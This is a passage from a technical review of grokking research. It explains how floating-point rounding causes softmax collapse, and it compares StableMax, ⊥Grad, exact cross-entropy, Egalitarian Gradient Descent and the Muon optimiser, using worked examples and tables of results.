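The loss on one example depends only on its logit margin, which is how far the correct answer's logit z_t exceeds the combined score of all the others:

m = z_t − ln(sum of e^(z_j) over the wrong answers j).

The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient on the correct logit is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient on each wrong logit is the probability the network gives that answer. In exact arithmetic these gradients add up to zero.

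A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. Adding less than half of that gap to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. Standard code computes the loss by adding e^(−m) to 1, where m is the margin, so it loses e^(−m) once this falls below 2⁻²⁴. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the resulting limit on the margin, 24 ln 2, or about 16.6.

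Logits of 9, −9 and −9, with the first answer correct, are past this limit. Their margin is 18 − ln 2, or about 17.3, and e^(−17.3) is about 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, roughly half of 2⁻²⁴.

| | Exact value | Standard 32-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

32-bit arithmetic can represent values down to about 10⁻³⁸, so the information disappears only because the code adds a tiny number to 1. Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. It happens at a margin of about 5.5 with bf16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, and at about 36.7 with 64-bit numbers.

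The optimiser affects how quickly the margin, m, grows. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient shrinks like e^(−m), so in the simplest models the margin grows only with the logarithm of time. Adam keeps taking sizeable steps even when the gradient is small, so the margin can grow much faster.

### Learning that stops too early

Prieto and colleagues trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When they used 40% of the pairs for training, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped at about the point where softmax collapse set in. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while in 16-bit arithmetic the collapse came sooner and test accuracy stopped rising earlier. They saw the same pattern with plain gradient descent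 when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, so the pattern does not depend on Adam.

This is good evidence that rounding can stop learning, because only the precision changed. It leaves open why the network failed to generalise with 40% of the pairs, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

In another test, they took a network that was generalising and, from epoch 6,000, multiplied the logits of the correct answers by zero to remove the gradient on those answers, as the collapse does. Generalisation stopped. But as they describe it, the change also sets those logits to zero inside the softmax, which alters all the probabilities, so the network may have stopped generalising for that reason instead.

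### StableMax

StableMax avoids the rounding error by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is zero or more, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative.

The probability of each answer is its value of s divided by the sum of all the values. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the values are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.98, and the wrong answers still count in the sum. Logits of this form would have to reach several thousand before 32-bit arithmetic rounded the wrong answers' values out of the sum.

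With StableMax and no weight decay, the same feed-forward network generalised from 40% of the pairs, though still after a delay. It also generalised on other standard tasks, including a parity task of the kind Xu, Ni and colleagues used. Prieto and colleagues report similar success with transformers.

The weight norm rose substantially in these runs, so grokking does not require a falling norm. This counts against the simplest reading of *Omnigrok*. The output weights also came to consist of a few frequencies, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, so that structure may not require weight decay. Prieto and colleagues themselves call the frequency result superficial.

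StableMax does more than prevent rounding errors. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, its gradient on the correct logit is about −0.002, which is 64,000 times larger than the exact softmax gradient. A network trained with softmax would therefore receive a very weak signal here even without rounding errors, so the success of StableMax doesn't show that rounding alone had held the network back.

Other changes to the loss had mixed results. Adding a penalty on the size of the logits led to grokking without weight decay, and so did replacing the exponential with the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2. Dividing the logits by 100,000 before the softmax only postponed the collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, prevented the collapse, but the network did not generalise fully. A related method in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) penalises the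 size of the hidden activations rather than the logits.

### ⊥Grad

StableMax allows the logits to keep growing. ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad") tries to prevent the growth by removing the part of the gradient that lies along the weights. If θ is the list of weights and g is the gradient, the optimiser receives

g⊥ = g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) θ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

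With two weights, θ = (3, 4), and a gradient g = (−3, −3), the calculation runs as follows. The product θ · g is −9 − 12 = −21, and θ · θ is 25, so the fraction is −0.84. Subtracting −0.84 × (3, 4) from the gradient gives

g⊥ = (−3 + 2.52, −3 + 3.36) = (−0.48, 0.36).

The projected gradient (−0.48, 0.36) is at right angles to the weights (3, 4), since 3 × (−0.48) + 4 × 0.36 = 0. Projection reduces the gradient's length from 4.24 to 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would have moved the weights to (3.3, 4.3) and increased their norm from 5 to 5.42. The projected step moves them to (3.048, 3.964), which changes their direction but leaves the norm almost unchanged at 5.0004.

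Prieto and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind always lowers the loss, unless the projection removes the entire gradient. With plain gradient descent and ⊥Grad, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On addition modulo 113, the feed-forward network's training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

Unlike the original Grokfast experiment, the study includes a baseline with tuned weight decay. Stronger decay shortened the feed-forward network's delay, but at a decay of 8 the network could no longer generalise fully. ⊥Grad without weight decay was faster than the best of these settings, although the comparison covers only one network and task.

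The result is weaker as evidence that naive loss minimisation causes the delay, because ⊥Grad also holds the weight norm nearly constant. In *Omnigrok*, the delay almost disappeared when a transformer was trained at a fixed norm, so one would expect much the same outcome if the norm were the cause. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the weights grow while dividing the logits by a factor that keeps their overall scale fixed.

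### Weight decay and squared error reconsidered

On this account, weight decay works because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which naive loss minimisation pushes them. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why generalisation is delayed with weight decay but not with ⊥Grad. With weight decay, enlarging the weights at first lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty on their size, so the network keeps scaling up, a stage that ⊥Grad skips. Later the two effects balance, and only changes in other directions still lower the total loss.

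They explain grokking with squared-error loss in a similar way. Squared error compares each output with a fixed target, so scaling the outputs without limit would eventually overshoot the target and raise the loss. This explanation fits the shallow networks of Kumar and colleagues, which grokked without weight decay. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, even with squared error, so preventing unlimited scaling is not always enough.

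Enlarged weights can prolong the delay through rounding as well as through lazy training. In an experiment with 200 MNIST digits and weights enlarged a hundredfold, nearly all the training examples were in softmax collapse. Training could not get the network out of this state without weight decay, which shrank the weights until the gradients returned.

This account is best supported for homogeneous networks, where enlarging every weight always scales the logits. Bias terms and skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it, break that rule. Prieto and colleagues found similar alignment in networks with bias terms, but they have no proof that larger weights would lower the loss in those networks.

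The ⊥Grad paper notes that the last layer was homogeneous in all its networks, so enlarging that layer alone always scales the logits. This makes the argument more general but exposes a gap in the ⊥Grad formula. A change to the last layer alone is not parallel to the full weight vector, so projecting against that vector does not completely remove the change. Projecting each layer's gradient against that layer's own weights would remove it.

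### Slingshots

Before the work on softmax collapse, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described a cycle late in training that they called a slingshot. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, they used the set-up of Power and colleagues' best-known run, modular division with Adam and no weight decay. During the long wait before test accuracy rose, the norm of the last layer grew rapidly, the training loss suddenly spiked, and the norm levelled off before the cycle began again.

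The hidden features hardly changed while the norm grew but changed quickly around the spikes, often as test accuracy jumped. In training without regularisation, Thilak and colleagues saw grokking almost only in runs with slingshots. This gave reason to suspect that the spikes helped the network generalise.

They tested this by changing Adam's ε, a small constant added to the number by which Adam divides each step. Raising it from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ removed the slingshots, and the network did not generalise within 500,000 steps. But a large ε also stops Adam from amplifying gradients much smaller than ε, and most gradients become that small once a network has fitted its data. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε could stop grokking before any softmax collapse. The lack of slingshots may therefore not be why the network failed to generalise.

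Thilak and colleagues also found that the transformer could generalise without the spikes. With suitable weight decay, it did so about as well and much sooner.

#### Rounding as the cause of the spikes

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the spikes to softmax collapse. They trained networks with Adam and no weight decay on modular division and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The spikes disappeared when they converted only the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss, leaving the weights in 32-bit form. If the optimiser or the shape of the loss had caused the spikes, they should have persisted after this change.

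Their explanation starts from the gradients in the table above. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits sum to zero, so the average of the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class, does not move. After the collapse, only the positive gradients on the wrong answers remain, so each step pushes the average weight vector away from the average of the features entering that layer. The features in turn move away from the average weight vector, and both grow exponentially.

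At first this affects all the logits almost equally, so the predictions do not change. But examples with smaller margins drift faster, and eventually a few fall back below the limit of about 16. Their gradients on the correct answer then return abruptly. Because gradients have been tiny for a long time, Adam divides the returning ones by a very small number and takes a huge step.

Liu, Cao and colleagues estimate that this gives a step of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per weight, which matches the steps they measured at a spike. Just before the spike, the measured steps were about 10⁻⁵, but the same formula would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the gradient kept a constant sign. The formula therefore accounts for the step size at the spike better than for the increase from the steps before it.

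A stronger test was to restore the broken balance by subtracting the average of the logit gradients from each one, so that they added up to zero again. This made the spikes disappear. Without this correction, spikes occurred in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs across four types of network, though not in the convolutional network ResNet18, which has skip connections. Its probability on wrong answers fell too quickly for the exponential growth to take hold.

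The spikes can still help by accident. In the modular division run, each spike coincided with a rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu, Cao and colleagues conjecture that the spikes move the network out of solutions that generalise badly. Other changes, such as the weight decay that Thilak and colleagues tried, achieve the same result far sooner.

### Computing cross-entropy exactly

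The methods so far avoid the rounding error by changing the loss, the gradient or the precision. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the calculation so that the error does not occur. It computes the margin from the wrong answers alone, then the loss as ln(1 + e^(−m)), using a standard function that is accurate when e^(−m) is tiny. The gradient on the correct logit is minus the sum of the gradients on the wrong ones, so the gradients always sum to zero. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, this gives the exact values in the table. The calculation stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, where e^(−m) becomes too small for 32-bit numbers.

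The exact calculation leaves the loss function mathematically unchanged, so it is a cleaner test of rounding than StableMax. Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 31, using AdamW and a weight decay of 1. After 10,000 epochs with 32-bit arithmetic, average test accuracy was 100% with the exact calculation and 94% with the standard one. The model also generalised sooner with the exact calculation for all five seeds. With the standard calculation, accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered as the margin reached the limit.

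Without weight decay, the effect was larger. On a² + b² modulo 97, two-layer feed-forward networks performed similarly with both calculations until test accuracy reached 61%, at around step 1,250. With the standard calculation, the margin then reached 16.6 and a spike cut test accuracy to 23%, whereas test accuracy kept rising to 85% with the exact calculation. On a³ + b, a spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%. These drops show that slingshots can also destroy generalisation.

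Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes seemed useful in the earlier work because they acted like an unplanned cut in the learning rate, which can help late in training. Some of those networks rescaled their hidden values to a standard size before the output layer, so larger weights in the earlier layers did not produce larger logits. A spike enlarged those weights, and each later step then changed their direction less.

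#### Weight decay does not always prevent collapse

Liu, Cao and colleagues expect weight decay to keep the margin below the limit in ordinary training. The runs on addition modulo 31 reached it despite a weight decay of 1, and Barron and colleagues explain why. When training settles, Adam's step for each weight must cancel the weight decay. Leaving out Adam's averaging, that step is proportional to

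g/(|g| + ε).

While the gradient g is much larger than ε, this is close to 1 or −1 however small the gradient becomes, so the margin keeps growing. Once g is smaller than ε, the step shrinks and weight decay can balance it. Because the gradient falls like e^(−m), the margin settles at about

m = ln(1/ε).

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. With an ε of 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, just below the limit, and the standard calculation settles without spikes. So whether the collapse occurs can depend on the default value of ε, which most experimenters never change.

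Barron and colleagues tested the formula by training with three values of ε. With the exact calculation, the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, against predictions of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The table gives the average percentage test accuracy in those experiments. "Zero-sum gradient" is the correction by Liu, Cao and colleagues.

| Loss and precision | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
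| Exact, 16-bit | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Exact, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Exact, 64-bit | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Standard, 16-bit | 93.3 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Zero-sum gradient, 32-bit | 97.9 | 48.9 | 49.3 |

Each figure averages only three to five runs. In 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations for the standard calculation are about 4 to 8 points, so a single difference of a few points means little. But the exact calculation did better than the standard one in both formats at every value of ε. The standard calculation in 64-bit arithmetic did as well as the exact one until the predicted margin reached the 64-bit limit of 36.7.

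The zero-sum correction removes the spikes, but the gradient is still too small. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, it turns the collapsed gradients into exactly one third of the true ones. With 31 roughly equally unlikely answers, it would recover only about one thirty-first of the true gradient, which may be why those networks stalled at a margin of about 19 when ε was small.

The first published code for the exact calculation returned undefined gradients when all but one of the logits were effectively minus infinity. Such logits occur routinely inside transformers, which use these very negative values to hide later symbols from earlier ones. Maaz found the error with an automated test that feeds random logits to the function and checks that the gradients of each output probability add up to zero. Maaz proposed a fix, and Barron and colleagues corrected their code. They say the internal version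 that produced their results did not have the error.

### The delay that remains in exact arithmetic

Rounding can turn a long delay into a permanent failure and can make generalisation unstable after it has begun, but it does not explain the ordinary delay in networks trained with weight decay. In the experiments on addition modulo 31, the standard calculation in 16-bit arithmetic collapsed at a margin of only 5.5, but the networks reached 93% test accuracy on average.

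*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) compares the length of the delay in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, using a task with modulus 59 and networks whose weight norm stays fixed. At a norm of 62, no example collapsed in either format, and the median time to generalise was about 12,750 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and 12,160 in 64-bit, so nearly all of that time must have had a cause other than rounding error. At a norm of 68, rounding error seems to have shortened the delay. In 32-bit arithmetic, 31% of the examples collapsed and the networks generalised after about 25,400 steps, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic they had not generalised after 60,000.

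A delay can also appear without softmax, as in the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a smaller example. Its two-weight model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single addition, 1 + 1 = 2, with squared error and weight decay. Within about ten steps the weights are near (0, 2), which fits the example but does not add other numbers correctly. Weight decay then takes a few hundred steps to move them to about (1, 1), the smallest-norm solution that fits the example, and the model can then add any two numbers.

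Naive loss minimisation would occur in exact arithmetic too, because larger logits lower the cross-entropy. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Preventing the collapse helps little at that speed. Adam makes learning without weight decay feasible by amplifying the shrinking gradients, but even with Adam and the exact calculation, test accuracy on a² + b² reached only 85%. Barron and colleagues reached 100% on the same task with a weight decay of 0.2 and a larger ε, so weight decay probably does more than prevent rounding errors.

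Prieto and colleagues' feed-forward network, which first suggested a numerical cause, failed to generalise from 40% of the pairs without weight decay but succeeded with StableMax. StableMax both reduces rounding error and strengthens the gradient, so either change could be responsible. Training the same network with the exact cross-entropy, still without weight decay, would show whether rounding was the only obstacle.

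## Equalising learning speed across gradient directions

⊥Grad removes one direction from the gradient. Egalitarian Gradient Descent and the optimiser Muon keep all the directions but make the weights move about equally fast along each. Both methods fit the idea that a network ordinarily learns much more slowly along some directions than others, and cannot generalise until the slow ones catch up.

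### Why a slow direction can cause a delay

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose the training loss is

½(x² + 0.01y²),

where x and y are the distances of the weights from their best values. The curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises, is 1 in the x direction and 0.01 in the y direction. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh at each step. Cutting that error to 1% of its starting value therefore takes about

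ln(100)/(ηh)

steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 46 steps for x and 4,600 for y.

If both errors start at 1, the loss has fallen by 99% after 46 steps, but the error in y is still 0.955. Raising the learning rate helps, but above 2 the error in x grows at every step. At a learning rate of 1, x reaches its best value in one step, while y still takes about 460.

This slowness delays generalisation only if errors in the slow direction count for more in the test loss than in the training loss. The training loss above gives an error in y a hundredth of the weight of an equal error in x. If the test loss uses the same weights, the two losses fall together. If it instead gives x and y equal weight, the test loss after 46 steps is still 46% of its starting value. If the slow direction only fits noise in the training labels, learning it sooner makes the test loss worse.

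### Egalitarian Gradient Descent

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, apply this reasoning to the gradient of each layer. That gradient is a matrix G, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its principal directions. Writing G as USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S the singular values, their method (EGD) replaces it with

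G̃ = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G = UVᵀ.

The directions stay the same and every nonzero singular value becomes 1. This is called orthogonalisation.

Suppose x and y are the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 weight matrix whose other entries are already at their best values. The gradient's singular values start at 1 and 0.01. EGD sets both to 1, so each step moves both weights by 0.1, and they reach the target together after ten steps. But the steps don't get shorter near the target, so weights that start at 1.05 end up jumping between 0.05 and −0.05. In practice, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switch EGD off once validation accuracy is high enough.

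#### What the theorem covers

Their theorem covers a linear model with two inputs, trained by ordinary gradient descent on squared error. The inputs are normally distributed with variances 1 and ε, and the label is the sign of the first input. The first input is at least s from zero in every training example, so even a tilted boundary classifies nearly all the training examples correctly. The test set contains only points that a boundary tilted by an angle θ would misclassify.

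For a large training set, the test error stays at 100% until the model's boundary has turned far enough, and then falls. If the second weight starts at a large value u, the wait is about

ln(τ)/(ηε), with τ = |u|m₂/(m₁ tan θ).

Here m₁ is the average size of the first input in the training set and m₂ is the average of its square. (The paper defines τ with a multiplication by tan θ, but its derivation leads to a division by tan θ.) With a small starting value, the corollary gives a much shorter wait that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

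For example, with s = 1, θ = 45°, u = 2, ε = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model classifies over 99% of its training examples correctly within about 20 steps, but its test error stays at 100% until about step 1,200. The test error then falls to 5% by about step 4,200, a much more gradual improvement than the jump usually seen in grokking.

The theorem relies on the training and test sets having different distributions. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also analyse a version in which both come from the same distribution, and find that the test error can still plateau for about 1/(ηε) steps. With a large training set, however, the training error would plateau too, so this would be slow learning rather than grokking.

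The theory also uses a different method from EGD. In the linear model, the remedy multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is Newton's method for this loss and shrinks both errors by the same factor at each step. EGD would not have this effect there, because a model with one output has a gradient with a single row and therefore only one singular value. EGD would change the length of that gradient but not its direction. The analysis shows how unequal speeds can cause a delay, but doesn't prove that EGD shortens it in a neural network.

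#### Results and cost

The main experiments used two-layer networks and applied EGD only to the hidden layer. For modular arithmetic, the networks trained on half the pairs. The table gives the epochs and elapsed time needed to reach 95% test accuracy on addition. Column normalisation is a variant that needs less computation and divides each column of the gradient by its length.

| Modulus | Plain gradient descent | EGD | Column normalisation |
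|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 10,099 (133 s) | 222 (12.5 s) | 863 (15.4 s) |
| 97 | 5,392 (157 s) | 116 (10.9 s) | 328 (10.3 s) |
| 127 | 3,293 (124 s) | 62 (11.4 s) | 133 (5.9 s) |

EGD reduced the number of epochs by a factor of 45 to 53. Computing the singular values made each epoch three to five times slower, so the elapsed time fell by a factor of 11 to 14. Results on multiplication were similar.

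EGD also sped up learning on sparse parity, where the label depends on a few hidden bits of a long string. With two relevant bits out of 400, EGD took 109 epochs instead of 7,873. With three out of 100 it took 115 instead of 1,784, and with four out of 50 it took 254 instead of 5,273. Column normalisation never reached 95% on the four-bit task.

A randomised approximation reduces computation by finding only the strongest directions and dropping the others. With 20 directions kept, the two-bit task took 890 epochs instead of 109, but the three-bit task took 99 instead of 115, so the weakest directions seem to matter on some tasks and not on others. Keeping 40 gave the fastest result on the two-bit task but failed on the four-bit one. The number of directions therefore needs tuning, although Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob describe EGD itself as free of extra settings.

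EGD also changes the length of each step. An orthogonalised gradient with r nonzero singular values has length √r, however small the original gradient was. After a network has fitted its training data, plain gradient descent takes shorter and shorter steps, while EGD's steps keep their length. The published settings use the same learning rate for every method on a given task, so some of the speed-up may come from longer steps rather than from equal speeds across directions. Zhou and colleagues had already found that rescaling the gradient to a fixed length can help by itself. A useful control would rescale the ordinary gradient to length √r while keeping the ratios between its singular values.

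In a two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97, EGD was slightly slower than Grokfast. With Lee and colleagues' code and settings, Grokfast reached 95% accuracy after 910 steps and EGD after 1,170. Adam, the baseline, took 55,780 steps, and was also very slow in the original Grokfast experiment. EGD made training very unstable, but the randomised version was stable and took 980 steps. On MNIST, where the threshold was 85%, EGD took 700 steps and Grokfast 1,800.

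Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob argue that Grokfast and EGD have a similar effect. But Grokfast amplifies the parts of the gradient that change slowly over time, while EGD amplifies the parts that are weak in a single gradient, even if those parts change quickly.

### How Muon orthogonalises its updates

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reports that developers have since used it to train large language models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4. Muon orthogonalises the accumulated momentum instead of the current gradient. It normally trains only the hidden layers' weight matrices, while AdamW trains the embeddings and output layer.

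Muon avoids computing singular values. It divides the momentum matrix by its overall size to get a matrix X, and then repeats a Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each iteration keeps the principal directions and replaces every singular value s with a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, usually with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The table shows how the singular values of one strong and one weak direction change over the iterations.

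| Iterations | Strong direction | Weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.034 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | about 1 |

Five iterations make the two speeds nearly equal, though not exactly 1. A single iteration leaves the strong direction 24 times faster than the weak one.

### Does Muon make networks generalise sooner?

*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compares Muon with AdamW for training a transformer. The paper mentions seven tasks but lists six: addition, multiplication, division, exponentiation and greatest common divisors modulo 97, and the parity of ten-bit numbers. It tests each optimiser with softmax, StableMax and sparsemax, three ways of turning logits into probabilities. Sparsemax can give some answers a probability of exactly zero. Muon took an average of 102.9 epochs to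 reach 95% validation accuracy, and AdamW took 153.1.

That average covers every task and softmax variant, and without separate results for each, we can't tell whether Muon helped throughout or mainly on one slow task. For addition and division, the networks trained on 80% of the pairs. One would expect little delay with that much data, so some of these times may reflect ordinary learning speed. Tveit and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant. Their p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸ is too small for their t-statistic of 5.02, but that t-statistic would still be significant.

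#### Which part of Muon matters

Tveit and colleagues credited Muon's faster grokking to both its orthogonalised momentum and the way it scales updates. Wang tested the two separately in a July 2026 preprint. If a weight matrix has more outputs than inputs, the scaling multiplies each update by the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, which in effect raises that layer's learning rate. Other updates are left unchanged.

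Wang trained one-layer transformers on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and five seeds. The table gives the average first-crossing and stable generalisation times at a 95% threshold.

| Optimiser for the hidden layers | First crossing | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalisation alone | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Scaling alone | 3,088 | 4,932 |

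On addition, Muon's benefit came from orthogonalisation. Orthogonalisation alone was 1.36 times faster than AdamW measured by first crossing and 2.6 times faster by stable time, and its difference from full Muon could be due to chance. Scaling alone was no better than AdamW and varied widely between seeds.

This does not establish that equal speeds are the reason, because orthogonalisation, like EGD, also fixes the length of each step, whereas the scaling-only variant takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks.

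#### Other learning rates and operations

The advantage over AdamW depends on the learning rate. Wang repeated the comparison at three rates with four seeds each and found the following first-crossing times.

| Learning rate | AdamW | Full Muon | Orthogonalisation alone | One iteration, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 runs) | 5,481 | 5,925 | 4,875 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 1,738 | 1,512 |
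| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 731 | 662 |

At the highest learning rate, AdamW was slightly faster than full Muon. Raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 also saved more steps than switching to Muon at 0.001. If each method uses the learning rate at which it is fastest, orthogonalisation alone is only 1.15 times as fast as AdamW.

On multiplication, full Muon took 1,850 steps and AdamW 2,250. On subtraction, full Muon was slower, taking 8,925 steps to AdamW's 5,850, and one of its five runs never reached the threshold. Wang attributes the slowdown to the scaling, because removing it while keeping full orthogonalisation cut the time to 6,230 steps, though this was still slower than AdamW. Wang writes in the preprint that the variants without scaling beat AdamW on subtraction, but only the one-iteration variant did, at 5,040 steps.

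### Crossing sooner and collapsing later

More equal learning speeds do not always make a model reach high test accuracy sooner. Wang found that one Newton–Schulz iteration without scaling first crossed 95% after 1,395 steps on average across eight seeds, compared with 1,750 for full Muon, which uses five iterations. But in six of the eight runs, test accuracy later fell as low as 23 to 38%. One iteration took 3,800 steps on average to cross 95% stably, more than twice Muon's 1,750. At the lowest learning rate, one iteration was both faster than full Muon and stable.

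Wang suggests, but does not test, that with incomplete orthogonalisation, weight decay lets the network drift away from the solution that generalises. Step length may matter too. A single iteration can give the normalised matrix a length of at most about 3.4, while five can give a 128 × 128 matrix a length of around 10. Steps are therefore shorter with one iteration, which makes the same weight decay relatively stronger. This could speed up generalisation but also make the network more likely to drift from the generalising solution.

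Full Muon was also less stable than it appeared in the five-seed comparison. In the learning-rate comparison, at a rate of 0.001, it again first crossed the threshold after 1,856 steps, but its average stable time was 4,744 steps, compared with 6,044 for AdamW. Those runs may have been longer, which would have left more time for a late drop.

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi found the same problem in runs of up to 100,000 steps (*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, 2026). They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. All nine Muon settings, each using five iterations, generalised, but accuracy later fell below 95% in all nine networks, dropping as low as 0.78%. Seven of the eleven AdamW settings generalised, and four of those later collapsed.

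The collapses are partly due to the rounding error behind softmax collapse. When the loss is close to zero, Muon keeps changing the hidden layers' weights almost as fast as before, while the embeddings and output layer, trained by AdamW, change more slowly. The average hidden vector grows very large, so even a small change to the output layer can shift the logits enough to ruin the predictions. In five runs, Janati and colleagues switched to an accurate calculation of the cross-entropy after the network had generalised. Measured test accuracy then stayed at or above 98.86% up to step 100,000. Cutting Muon's learning rate tenfold instead did not prevent the collapse in any of the five runs.

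Rounding is only part of the explanation. In networks that rescaled their hidden vectors to a standard size, all four runs collapsed even though they used the accurate calculation from the start. Updates to the embeddings caused the damage in those runs. When Janati and colleagues froze the embeddings and output layer after generalisation, test accuracy stayed above 95% in all five runs.

The measured speed-up depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The AdamW setting was selected for stability and the Muon setting for speed. With these settings, the median time to generalise over five seeds was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW, a ratio of 1.54. The fastest single-seed results were 5,400 steps for Muon and 6,300 for AdamW, a ratio of 1.17. Muon's times varied by 100 steps between seeds, compared with 7,700 for AdamW. The speed-up was larger in a two-layer transformer, where Muon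 took 2,300 steps and AdamW 5,100.

### Are equal speeds the cause?

Making learning speeds exactly equal across gradient directions does not always remove the delay. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. They orthogonalised the hidden layer's gradient exactly, used no momentum, and gave every update the same length. All 20 networks still generalised late. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, training accuracy was 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

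The networks started with large first-layer weights and used weight decay, so the time needed to shrink those weights may explain the delay in generalisation. If so, orthogonalisation can remove a delay caused by weak gradients but not the slow process that *Omnigrok* describes, because it does not speed up weight decay.

Learning at equal speed in every direction is not necessarily the fastest way to generalise. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) introduced Go-MUON, which rescales the momentum before and after orthogonalising it. The rescaling depends on the typical sizes of the layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs, so the final update moves at different speeds in different directions. When trained on half of the pairs, Go-MUON reached 99% test accuracy on addition modulo 103 after 290 steps, compared with 2,320 for Muon. For modulus 107, Go-MUON took 220 steps and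 Muon took 4,520. Both optimisers fitted the training data in about 65 steps, so nearly all of the difference was in the delay between fitting and generalising.

The ratios of 8 and 20.5 come from one seed per modulus, and Che chose the learning rates using the same runs. Muon's time nearly doubled between two very similar tasks, which suggests that chance had a large effect. The Go-MUON network for modulus 107 also fell below 99% later and did not stay above that level until after step 4,470. The results are a reason to test unequal speeds further, but they cannot establish how much unequal speeds help.

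### Whether faster training reaches the same solution

Wang also measured the spectral norm of the weights, which is their largest singular value, at the point where each network generalised. It was 5.5 with full Muon, 6.2 with orthogonalisation alone and 15.9 with AdamW. Part of this gap comes from how much each method can raise the norm in one step. Before scaling, a Muon step at a learning rate of 0.001 can raise a matrix's spectral norm by little more than 0.001. AdamW can change every entry by about 0.001, which in a 128 × 128 matrix can raise the spectral norm by up to 0.128.

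The embeddings differed too. With AdamW, a few frequencies held most of the embedding's power, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, while Muon spread the power almost evenly across frequencies. Wang measured this with a score that is higher when fewer frequencies dominate, and found 0.085 for AdamW and 0.022 for Muon. If the score is the usual sum of squared shares over the 48 frequencies, a perfectly even spectrum would give 0.021.

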